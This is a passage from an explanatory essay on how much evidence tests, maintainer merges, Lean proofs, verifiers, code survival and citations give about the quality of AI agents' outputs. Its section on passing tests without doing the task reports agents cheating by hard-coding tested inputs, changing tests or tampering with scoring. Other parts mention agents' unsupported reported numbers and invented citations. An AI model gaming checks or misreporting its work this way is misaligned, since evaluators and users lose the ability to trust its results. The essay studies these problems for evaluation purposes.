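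Tests made stricter to catch wrong patches can easily reject valid ones. Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests and had to correct those for 53 of the 500 tasks, because they required details of the developers' own fix. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many valid patches a stricter test accepts, as well as how many wrong ones it rejects.

### Hard tasks and repeated attempts

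An attempt that passes is also less likely to be good when fewer of the agent's attempts are good. The table shows this for 1,000 patches at three levels of difficulty, assuming, as in the patch example, that 95% of good patches and 30% of bad ones pass.

| Share of attempts that are good | Good patches that pass | Bad patches that pass | Share of passing patches that are good | Share of failing patches that are good |
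|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 760 | 60 | 93% | 22% |
| 40% | 380 | 180 | 68% | 5% |
| 10% | 95 | 270 | 26% | 1% |

Every row uses the same tests, but on hard tasks there are so many bad attempts that most of the passing patches are bad.

The last column helps explain the results of OpenAI's audit. When an agent's work is mostly good, a larger share of its failures are good patches that the tests rejected. In METR's small check from the first section, maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch on only one of 27 issues. The two findings are compatible, because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Even on a task with flawed tests, a patch may also fail because it is wrong.

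Harder tasks do not necessarily have stricter tests. Yu and colleagues applied their method to part of SWE-Bench Pro, where the top system's score was 33 points lower than on SWE-bench Verified. The method lowered average scores by 16.5 points, slightly more than the 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

When a patch fails, the agent can usually try again. Suppose 10% of its attempts are good and it makes independent attempts until one passes. Each attempt has a 9.5% chance of being a good patch that passes and a 27% chance of being a bad patch that passes. Because these chances are the same for every attempt, the patch that finally passes is good 26% of the time, however many attempts it took.

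Retrying raises the pass rate. With one attempt at each of 100 tasks, the agent would have about 37 passing patches. With unlimited attempts, its pass rate would be 100%, even though 74 of the 100 passing patches would be bad.

The calculation assumes that all the tasks are equally hard for the agent. If the agent always solves 10 of the 100 tasks and never solves the other 90, the figure for first attempts is still 26%. With unlimited retries, however, a bad patch eventually passes on each of the 90 tasks, so only 10% of the passing patches are good. Anyone who relies on a pass therefore needs to know how many attempts came before it.

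Agents often use test results to revise a failed patch instead of starting again. Wu and colleagues report an experiment in which two older models revised their patches after seeing the results of AI-written tests. Before the revisions, 229 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed those tests, but 50 of them (21.8%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. Afterwards, 251 passed, but 64 of them (25.5%) failed the hidden tests. For GPT-4o, the share that failed the hidden tests rose from 33.0% to 35.9%. Overall, revising helped Sonnet produce 8 more patches that passed both sets of tests, but also led to 14 more that passed only the AI-written ones.

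### Whether maintainers would merge what passes

The share of passing patches found to be bad depends heavily on the second check. Three studies of SWE-bench Verified used increasingly demanding second checks.

| Second check | Passing patches examined | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All of the project's own tests | 877 from three systems | 7.8% |
| AI-strengthened tests | 11,041 from 30 systems | 19.8% |
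| Maintainers' decision whether to merge | 265 from five models | About half, after adjustment for noise |

The patches came from different systems, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Wu and colleagues and *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) both describe the audit in the first row. The audit also compared how the agents' patches and the developers' fixes behaved on new inputs, and found suspicious differences in 260 of the 877 patches. People examined 77 of these and judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because nobody had specified what the code should do in those cases.

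The last row comes from the METR study described in the first section. The maintainers didn't know whether a patch came from a person or an AI, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents. METR also asked them how close each patch was to being mergeable. Even when every patch more than 80% of the way there was counted as mergeable, the agents' scores were roughly half their test scores, so a lack of final polish doesn't fully explain the gap.

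Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried to turn such judgments into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. The maintainers listed the conditions a patch must meet before they would merge it, and a patch that misses any of these "blockers" scores zero. Programs check some of the conditions, and an AI model judges others, such as readability.

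One task asks for a helper function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for only the first line of multi-line warnings and sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The program behaves correctly, so it would pass an ordinary test. But if someone later changed where the helper sends warnings, only the first line of these warnings would go to the new destination. The maintainer had made this flaw a blocker.

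Lu and colleagues also tried to reduce both kinds of test error:

- They run the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where the tests should fail. A test that passes there doesn't detect the problem.
- Each task's author tries to pass with a deliberately wrong solution, which exposes tests that are too weak.
- The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference solution, which exposes tests that are too strict.
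- When a valid patch uses different names or error messages, an AI model adapts the tests to it.

Cognition reports that its benchmark is an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, but in its announcement it describes this as a reduction in false positives in one place and in all misclassifications in another. The figure also deserves some caution because Cognition measured its own benchmark.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. If the request mentions a bug in one part of the code and a parallel part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

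| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). These scores average points for quality, so they are not the share of patches that maintainers would merge. The tasks and grading criteria changed at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the fall comes from stricter grading. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from 10.4 points to 27.8, which suggests the easier version had hidden large differences between models.

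In 80% of the new tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the fix the project merged, often because a review found faults in the merged fix. One of the merged fixes contained a security vulnerability. A later merge is useful evidence of an output's value, but maintainers also miss errors.

### Passing the test without doing the task

Bad patches can pass because the tests happen to miss their faults. An agent can also deliberately try to pass without doing the task, by writing code that gives the right answers only for the tested inputs, changing the tests, or interfering with the scoring program. A pass is then almost no evidence that the agent completed the task.

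Cheating rates vary widely between models. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published results from 25 test scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan designed these scenarios as safety tests, so the rates may be quite different in ordinary work. But they show that evaluators can't assume one false-positive rate for every agent. In the patch example, 70% of bad patches fail the tests. If an agent cheated to pass the tests in half of those cases, the false-positive rate would rise from 30% to 65%, and the likelihood ratio of a pass would fall from 3.17 to 1.46. A pass would then raise the probability that a patch is good from 40% to only 49%, instead of 68%.

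Evaluators can make cheating harder by hiding some tests until the agent has finished, then running them on a clean copy of the project. Wu and colleagues add that a test no longer counts as independent evidence once an agent has used the results to revise its work, even if the agent did nothing wrong. Cheating can also spread from one agent to another, as a later section explains.

### What a formal proof guarantees

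A test suite can try only finitely many inputs, whereas a proof can cover infinitely many. In a formal proof, both the theorem and the argument are written in a language exact enough for a program to check. Lean is the most prominent such language in recent AI mathematics. The claim that there are infinitely many prime numbers, for example, becomes a statement that for every natural number *n* there is a prime *p* greater than *n*:

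`∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p`

A formal proof is a long chain of elementary steps. A program called the kernel checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. Other software, including an AI model, can search for the proof by any method, because the kernel will reject it if a step is wrong. People therefore need to trust only the kernel and the computer running it, and the kernel is small enough for experts to inspect.

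If a proof assistant's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms behind it. Unless the kernel has a fault, the false-positive rate for whether the statement follows is practically zero, far lower than for any test suite or reviewer. Earlier failed attempts, however many, don't make an accepted proof less reliable.

We learn much less from a failed check than from a passed one. Lean rejects a proof if one small step is missing, even if the theorem is true and a mathematician would find the argument convincing. This strictness means Lean almost never accepts an invalid proof, but it also rejects many sound arguments, at least until someone has filled in every detail.

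### What a checked proof leaves open

The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant. Lean's conventions make mistakes easy. In its natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0, because there are no negative numbers to return, and dividing by zero also gives 0. An author who forgets this may state a different theorem from the intended one. A statement's assumptions can also contradict each other, in which case Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion.

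*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) examined a widely used collection of competition problems, each written in both ordinary language and Lean, and found that the two versions didn't match in more than half of them. The paper also tested AI systems on translating a problem into Lean and then proving it. Earlier work had reported success rates of 97% for translation and 69% for proof, which would suggest about 67% for the two steps together. The best combination of systems achieved about 36%.

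Errors in translating a theorem into Lean do the most damage when they make it easier to prove. If an error makes the statement false, someone will probably notice because no proof will check, but if it makes the statement trivial, an agent will quickly find a proof. Suppose that 1,000 open problems have Lean versions, and that 50 of these are easy because they were mistranslated. If an agent proves 10% of the 950 faithful statements and 90% of the easy ones, it produces 140 proofs, of which 45 (32%) are of mistranslated statements.

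| | Statements | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the original problem | 950 | 95 |
| Accidentally easy | 50 | 45 |

Only 5% of the statements were wrong, but 45 of the 140 accepted proofs (32%) prove the wrong thing. These figures are invented, but most of Gemini's technically correct solutions to Erdős problems, described in the first section, also missed the intended problem.

Readers also need to check which assumptions a proof uses. Lean lets authors add axioms, and it has a placeholder for missing proofs called `sorry`. Both are useful while work is in progress, but a finished proof that relies on them may have assumed the hard part. A single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three standard ones. The list doesn't include assumptions written into the theorem's statement, so someone has to read the statement too.

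The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers, shows how people and software can share the work of checking a proof. In November 2026 an AI research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof on the third day of a run, as The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The proof has a Lean certificate, and human experts have also read and understood it, according to *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) by Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after. Lean checks the individual steps, while the experts can judge whether the formal statement matches the conjecture and explain why the argument works.

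Experts already cared about that conjecture, so nobody had to ask whether a proof would matter. An agent that picks its own theorems can produce thousands of correct but pointless ones, and Lean will accept them all. A Lean proof also doesn't show that a result is new.

### Checking reported numbers

No program can check a whole research paper the way Lean checks a proof, but a program can check some parts, such as whether the numbers match the files that the agent's experiments produced. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, built a program to do this, using papers by nine AI agents on fifteen open research problems. Unlike the reviewers from the earlier section who inspected the artifacts, the program uses no AI model, so the same files always give the same result.

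After setting the program's thresholds, they labeled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. They excluded 45 that were not results, such as chosen parameters, traced 158 to the right source, and could not trace the other 53. Of those 53, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else. One paper reported the baseline's score as the score of its new method. Another reported a "multiplier" of 1.57 that matched only a line recording how long a step had taken. The remaining six were in none of the files, so the agent may have invented them or calculated them without saving the work.

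A program that only searched for each number accepted nearly all the supported numbers, but also 87–95% of the unsupported ones. A match therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, which makes it very weak evidence that a number is supported.

The stricter program compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same number in the results files. It then repeats the comparison with ten slightly different numbers, and certifies the original only if it scores higher than all of them. When one paper gave an entropy of 0.8749 bits, the program found 0.87487 under the label `half_chain_entropy_bits` and certified it. When another reported a result of 0.1000, the program found 24 matches, but the best match was a configuration setting, so it did not certify the number.

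Of the 85 numbers that the program certified, 78 were traceable to the right source. But it certifies only about 23% of the results in a paper. Most of the numbers it didn't certify were also traceable (57% in one sample and 72% in another), so a missing certificate doesn't show that an agent made a number up.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave the same evidence to Claude Opus 5.5, whose strengths were the opposite of the program's. The model recognized 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the program. Among the numbers not used in tuning, the model and the program agreed on 52, of which 51 were traceable. The program could therefore certify the numbers it can and leave the model to sort the rest for human review.

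The program certified 76% of the numbers in papers by GPT-6 Astra but only 14% in papers by Claude Opus 5.5, although an AI judge had rated Opus's papers highly for integrity. The judge checked only two or three number-related criteria per paper, so it may have looked mainly at the headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis, because some of Opus's numbers were traceable but appeared in sentences too crowded for the program to match.

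A certificate shows that a number came from the experiment the paper describes. The experiment may still be badly designed, or the agent may have run it twenty times and reported the best result.

### Public verifiers for mathematical constructions

Some mathematical problems require an object that is hard to find but easy to check. EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents work on such problems, publishes a checking program, or verifier, for each one. The site also has leaderboards and discussion boards. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents had set 11 new records there by May 2026.

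The best known concerns the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12. In eleven dimensions nobody knows the answer, but the agents raised the best known arrangement from 593 spheres to 604. The verifier measures how much each pair of spheres overlaps and adds up the overlaps:

penalty = sum over all pairs of max(0, 2 − distance between the two centers)

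The spheres have a radius of 1, so two of them overlap if their centers are less than 2 apart. An arrangement is valid only if the penalty is exactly zero. The partial scores are still useful, because an agent can use them to see whether it is getting closer to a valid arrangement.

Agents can download the verifier and test their work against it as often as they like. With ordinary software tests, this would encourage solutions that fit only the tests. This verifier checks the entire requirement, which for 604 spheres means all 182,106 pairs, so an agent can get a true zero only by solving the problem.

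However, ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits, so a verifier can miss very small overlaps in an arrangement. One agent reduced the penalty from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰, but the arrangement was still not valid. Bianchi and colleagues had to rewrite the verifier after launch to work with 80 digits. The agent then noticed that the quantities describing the arrangement were all close to whole numbers, and it rounded them to get an exact solution.

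The site's operators have kept finding such weaknesses, including invalid submissions and numerical overflow, because agents optimize their scores so aggressively. Some problems also can't be checked exhaustively. The verifier for one problem about prime numbers draws 10 million random samples, so passing it is more like passing a very large test suite than proving the result.

A submission must beat the current best by a minimum amount to take first place. The minimum differs between problems and excludes changes that are only rounding, but it can't measure how important an improvement is. The record for spheres in eleven dimensions rose by eleven, one of the largest improvements to it in decades. Another of the 11 records, for spreading 50 points over a sphere, went from 0.5134719 to 0.5134721.

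## Later use: merging, reuse and citation

Tests and reviews take place before anyone depends on an output. Later use can reveal faults that no test covers, such as when a patch makes the next feature hard to add. But people also use things because they are familiar, popular or already there. Later use is good evidence of quality only if people are less likely to use bad outputs, and that depends largely on what they check first.

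### What users check first

| Form of uptake | Usual delay | What the user has to check | How a bad output can get this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | Hours to weeks | Anything from the whole patch to nothing | The maintainer is busy or trusts the agent |
| Not reverted | Days to months | Nothing, unless something visibly breaks | The fault is rare or silent |
| Still in use | Months | Nothing; people only have to leave it alone | Nobody works on that part of the project |
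| Built upon | Months | That the parts they need work with their own | The fault is in a part they don't need |
| Cited | Months to years | Often only the title or abstract | The paper is well known or supports the author's argument |

Suppose that maintainers who check a patch merge 90% of good ones and 20% of bad ones, while maintainers who don't check merge everything.

| Share of maintainers who check | Good patches merged | Bad patches merged | Likelihood ratio of a merge |
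|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 20% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 95% | 60% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 99% | 92% | 1.1 |

If only a tenth of maintainers check what they merge, a merge is almost no evidence of quality. A use without any check has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is equally likely whether the output is good or bad, so even a thousand such uses add no evidence unless some of the users would have noticed a failure and stopped.

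### Merging

Most public data on agents' merged code come from AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on GitHub by August 2025. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) analyzes the agents' pull requests to projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark), along with 4,027 pull requests by humans.

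| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Merged changes with a revert within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | 6.1% |
| Human | 4,027 | 76.4% | 11.5% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | 12.5% |

These agents are more than a year old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The rates also aren't directly comparable. As Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) explain in *Will It Survive?*, developers who use Codex review its work before they open a pull request, so many of its bad patches probably never entered the data. The human pull requests also came from a smaller set of projects. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarizes an earlier comparison within the same popular projects, where maintainers accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's.

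Merge rates also vary with the kind of task. According to *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), maintainers merged 84% of the agents' documentation changes but only 55% of their performance improvements. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) studied another sample, in which Claude had the highest acceptance rate even though developers mainly used it in larger and more complex projects.

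Pooling the agents can even reverse a result. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) compares pull requests with and without a line that credits a co-author. Maintainers merged 55.6% of those with the line and 77.5% of those without it. But they merged Copilot's pull requests much more often with the line (55.1% versus 13.2%), and Devin's too (56.2% versus 29.4%). Codex accounts for half of all the pull requests, seldom includes the line and has a high merge rate, so it raises the overall rate for pull requests without the line. When Codex is left out, the merge rate is 23.7 percentage points higher with the line than without it.

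Merging also depends on a project's habits. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines agents' attempts to fix slow code. Each increase of ten percentage points in a project's earlier merge rate for agents' pull requests multiplied the odds of acceptance by 1.30. Maintainers merged or rejected some of Copilot's fixes without comment. These merged and rejected fixes had similar sizes and descriptions, but the merged ones came from projects with higher merge rates (77% versus 45%). Merging a patch without comment doesn't prove that nobody read it. Still, if the project predicts the decision and the patch's visible features don't, the decision is weaker evidence about the patch.

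Rejections are also hard to interpret. A study cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7% of rejected pull requests. Maintainers also close pull requests because someone else has already fixed the problem or nobody has time to finish the review.

Finally, the agent may not have written all of the merged code. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. The agent had made all the substantive changes in 67.1% of the pull requests, and a person had made some or all of those changes in 28.0%. The history of the rest was unclear. If a maintainer repairs a patch before merging it, the merge is partly evidence about the maintainer's work.

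### Reverts

A revert undoes a change that maintainers have already merged. In Kraishan's data, Codex's revert rate was about half the human rate, Devin's was somewhat higher than the human rate, and the other three agents' rates were statistically indistinguishable from it.

Kraishan identified reverts by searching for later commits (saved changes) that touched the pull request's most-changed file and had messages suggesting a revert. Such a commit may have undone someone else's change to the same file, which could be why the human rate is as high as 11.5%. The method also misses cases where developers rewrite bad code without calling it a revert. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) notes that reverts can come from a redesign or other maintenance rather than a defect.

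Even with perfect records, the absence of a revert would be weak evidence that a patch is good. Suppose 40% of patches are good, and maintainers revert 5% of good patches and 25% of bad ones. A revert then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 and lowers the probability that a patch is good to 12%. The absence of a revert has a ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.75, or 1.27, and raises the probability only to 46%.

### Outputs of different ages

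A patch merged yesterday has had no time to fail, and a paper from last month has had little time to attract citations, so the same observation means different things at different ages. The figures below are invented, except for the 90-day signal in the second row, which comes from the example in the first section.

| Observation | Share of good outputs | Share of bad outputs | Likelihood ratio | Probability of being good, starting from 40% |
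|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch still in use after 10 days | 98% | 90% | 1.09 | 42% |
| Patch still in use after 90 days | 90% | 25% | 3.60 | 71% |
| Paper uncited after 30 days | 95% | 99% | 0.96 | 39% |
| Paper uncited after two years | 10% | 50% | 0.20 | 12% |

A ranking by raw counts would treat the 30-day-old paper and the two-year-old paper as equally unsuccessful. It would also favor agents whose outputs are older.

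Statisticians call an observation right-censored if it ends before the event of interest happens. A patch still in use today is right-censored because nobody knows yet how long it will last. Survival analysis includes such patches for the time observed so far and makes no assumption about when they will be removed.

Suppose an agent has ten merged patches. Maintainers removed three of them after 20, 50 and 80 days. The other seven are still in use after 10, 30, 40, 70, 100, 120 and 150 days. For each removal, the Kaplan-Meier method counts the patches that were still in use and under observation just before it, and calculates the share that remained in use after it. It then multiplies these shares together.

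| Day of removal | Patches in use and observed until then | Share that survived | Estimated share of patches that last longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 8/9 | 89% |
| 50 | 6 | 5/6 | 74% |
| 80 | 4 | 3/4 | 56% |

The estimated chance that a patch lasts 90 days is therefore 56%. A simple count would give 70%, because seven of the ten patches are still in use, but four of those seven are less than 90 days old and may yet be removed.

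The method assumes that young patches will last about as long as older ones did. If the agent received a new model last month, the right-hand end of the curve describes only the old model's patches. With ten patches, any estimate is very rough.

### How long agents' code lasts

Rahman and colleagues applied survival analysis to 648,959 lines of code written by agents and people, from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects. They followed each line until a person or an agent changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025. By then, 28.0% of the agent-written lines and 34.5% of the human-written lines had been modified.

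The study summarizes the difference as a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly agents' lines and human lines in the same project are modified. A ratio below 1 means the agents' lines last longer. The ratio was 0.83 overall, but it was 1.01 in the first two weeks and 0.65 after 90 days, so the advantage appeared only later. It came mainly from Copilot and Codex, while Devin's code lasted about as long as human code.

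These figures give every pull request the same weight. Weighting every line equally instead gives a ratio of 0.91, with a confidence interval from 0.69 to 1.20, which is consistent with no difference. Rahman and colleagues illustrate how the weighting can change the result with an invented project that has 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody ever changes. The later changes affect 91% of the lines but only 1% of the pull requests.

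Other studies have reached different conclusions. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia, 2026) tracked code in 182 projects and found that agents' and humans' code was maintained at similar rates overall, but agents' code needed more corrective changes and introduced more security weaknesses. Another study found that human-written lines survived longer than lines from any of the five agents it studied, although it followed the code for only three weeks.

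Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) reanalyzed their own data in 88 ways in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* to find out how much of this disagreement comes from the methods. For code from supervised agents such as Copilot, the choice of method changed the size of the difference from human code but almost never its direction. For Devin, the conclusion depended on whether the analysis treated every line as independent. When it did, 15 of 22 versions showed that developers modified Devin's code sooner than human code. When it allowed for similarities among lines in the same project, only 3 did, which is no more than chance would produce.

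One commit can rewrite thousands of lines at once, so those lines provide far fewer than thousands of independent observations. Panels of AI reviewers have the same problem.

Findings about the reasons for changes are just as sensitive to method. In *Will It Survive?*, a simple keyword search classified 29.7% of the commits that modified agents' code as related to testing or security. The search treated the letters "auth" as a sign of security work, but they also occur in the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits. Matching whole words reduced the share to 3.9%. The later reanalysis found that Xia's result about corrective changes also depends on how researchers classify the commits.

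How long code survives does not measure its quality, even if survival is measured perfectly. A file's size and recent changes predicted better than its code did whether developers would modify it, scoring 0.78 against 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Code that nobody has a reason to change will last regardless of its quality. Faults can last too. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a finding that 22.7% of the agent-introduced problems that automated code analysis could detect were still in the latest version of the project.

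Building on an output should be better evidence of quality than leaving it alone, because the next developer has to make new work run on top of it. But evaluators need to look at what the new work does, because counting every later mention as an endorsement would include many repairs. The same paper describes research on pull requests that explicitly mention an earlier one by an agent. When the later pull request also came from an agent, more than half the time its purpose was to correct something.

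### Whether citations track quality

Citations are the slowest form of later use and have the longest record. Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, said that they reflect a source's utility rather than its quality, according to *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*. The paper adds that scientists often choose references because they will persuade readers.

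One way to test citations is to compare them with expert judgements. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same 166 papers independently, and the committees disagreed on a quarter of them. Seven years later, in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) looked up how often other papers had cited the 2014 submissions.

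| Comparison with later citations | Papers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score, accepted papers | 414 | 0.05 |
| Reviewers' prediction of impact, accepted papers | 414 | 0.16 |
| Reviewers' confidence in their own review, accepted papers | 414 | 0.25 |
| Quality score, rejected papers that appeared elsewhere | 680 | 0.22 |

Among accepted papers, the quality scores were unrelated to later citations. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were better at recognizing weak papers than at picking out the best.

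The correlation of 0.05 probably understates what the reviewers knew. Accepted papers mostly had high scores, and a narrow range of scores lowers a correlation even when the scores are informative. Scores and citations are also both imperfect measures of quality. A careful paper on a small topic might deserve its high score and still get few citations. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers felt more confident about clearly written papers, so the result for confidence may mean that citations partly reflect clear writing, which helps readers but doesn't make a result correct.

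Replication, which repeats a study with new data, is a more direct test of correctness. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) combined three projects that had tried to replicate 80 papers from leading journals in psychology, economics and general science. The papers that failed to replicate had 153 more citations on average than those that succeeded, or about 16 more a year. The gap persisted after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations of those papers mentioned the failed replication.

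Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and reviewers apply lower standards to interesting results. A simpler explanation is that surprising findings attract more attention and are more likely to be flukes, even when editors hold them to the same standards as other results.

A blog post with the same title, *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), corrects the press release, which had misreported 153 more citations as "153 times more". It also objects to sorting papers into replicable and nonreplicable after one replication attempt. A much larger project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), gives that objection some support. It replicated 49.3% of 164 papers by the usual statistical test, but the rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across its 13 ways of defining success.

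*Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that citations do not predict replicability at all. The evidence as a whole suggests that a high citation count is almost useless for judging whether a finding from a leading journal will replicate, and may even be a slightly bad sign. It is weaker evidence about how such papers differ from the many that nobody cites, because replication projects rarely include uncited papers.

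### How popularity feeds on itself

Citations also lead to more citations, because people find and trust work that others already use. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage. Later uses are therefore not independent of earlier ones.

Suppose two equally good papers have one citation each. Each new author cites one of them, with a probability equal to its share of the citations so far. In the long run, every possible split is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one paper will end up with more than 90% of the citations. If the authors chose independently, each paper would get about half.

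Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested the effect on 14,341 people, who could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the song and band names, and their downloads served as the measure of each song's quality. The others were divided at random among eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song, so each song had eight chances to become popular.

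The visible counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less so. They also made success harder to predict, because different songs became hits in different worlds. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment that sorted the songs by downloads. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could end up almost anywhere.

Each paper has only one citation history, so nobody can see how often it would have been cited under other circumstances. A website that hosts agents' outputs could reduce this problem by hiding usage counts from a random group of users. Users who see the counts would partly repeat earlier users' choices, so the group that can't see them would provide independent evidence.

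### The case for citations

One argument for citations is that science gradually stops citing mistakes. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied 228 papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that their citations fell by an average of 14% over 14 years. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* estimates a smaller fall of 5–9% for 98 articles, which was not statistically significant, and reports that fewer than 3% of the articles citing the original studies also cited the replication. Coupé and Reed (2022), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, found no citation penalty for failing to replicate among 204 replicated studies in economics. All three results are compatible with a small decline, but even a 14% fall leaves a paper that failed to replicate with most of its citations.

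Another argument is that many complaints about citation counts concern raw counts, which are easy to improve. Normalization divides a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field and age:

normalized score = citations ÷ average citations of papers from the same field and year

A mathematics paper with 6 citations scores 2.0 in a field where papers average 3. A biomedical paper of the same age with 20 citations scores 0.8 in a field where papers average 25. The mathematics paper has done better relative to its field.

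Normalizing citation counts by field and age makes old and new papers more comparable, but a new paper's score still rests on very few citations. If papers in a field average 0.05 citations in their first month, a single early citation produces a score of 20. Normalization also doesn't correct for fame, since two papers of the same age and field can differ greatly in visibility.

The best recent evidence in favor of citations comes from a comparison with human and AI reviews. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) selected ICLR 2025 submissions across the whole range of review scores. For 126 of these papers, it compared the scores with citations over 17 months. The three AI methods below used GPT-4o mini, which read only titles and abstracts.

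| Source of the score | Rank correlation with citations |
|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.568 |
| AI scoring five papers at a time | 0.380 |
| AI comparing papers in pairs | 0.308 |
| AI scoring one paper at a time | 0.238 |

The human scores correlated with citations much more strongly than in the NeurIPS study, and the correlation also held among accepted papers alone (0.430). The wide range of scores probably explains part of the difference. Huang and Zhou also excluded papers with no citations. They cite a study of ICLR 2020 that found weaker correlations, 0.17 among posters and 0.22 among rejected or withdrawn papers.

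Most of the AI scores added little to the human ones. Once Huang and Zhou accounted for the human scores, the correlation for pairwise comparisons fell to 0.140, which could be due to chance. Scoring five papers at a time kept a correlation of 0.304, so it may detect something that the human scores don't. Their sample was 126 papers from one conference, so they describe this as an idea to test rather than an established effect. A newer model that read the full papers might do considerably better.

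The study shows that citations contain some information about what experts value, because no score could predict citations if they were pure noise. It doesn't show that citations identify correct results, because reviewers and later authors could both prefer fashionable topics and clear writing.

### When AI models choose the references

AI models are starting to influence which papers get cited. In 2025, Andres Algaba and colleagues had GPT-4o suggest references for 10,000 papers from memory, and it favored highly cited work. This is unsurprising because famous papers are mentioned most often in the text a model learns from, but it strengthens cumulative advantage. If many authors ask the same model, their citations will also represent fewer independent judgments than the citation count.

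Agents sometimes cite papers that don't exist, as in the ResearchArena experiment. An invented reference doesn't add to a real paper's citation count, but it shows that the agent cited a source without opening it. The agent may not have opened its other references either, and each of those counts as a citation.

Agents can also read and cite each other's work. In 2025, Samuel Schmidgall and Michael Moor introduced AgentRxiv, a preprint server where groups of AI agents upload research reports and retrieve those of others. The agents had to find better ways of prompting a model to solve competition mathematics problems. Agents that could build on their own earlier reports raised the score by 11.4% relative to the baseline, more than agents working in isolation did. Several groups that shared their reports raised it by 13.7%.

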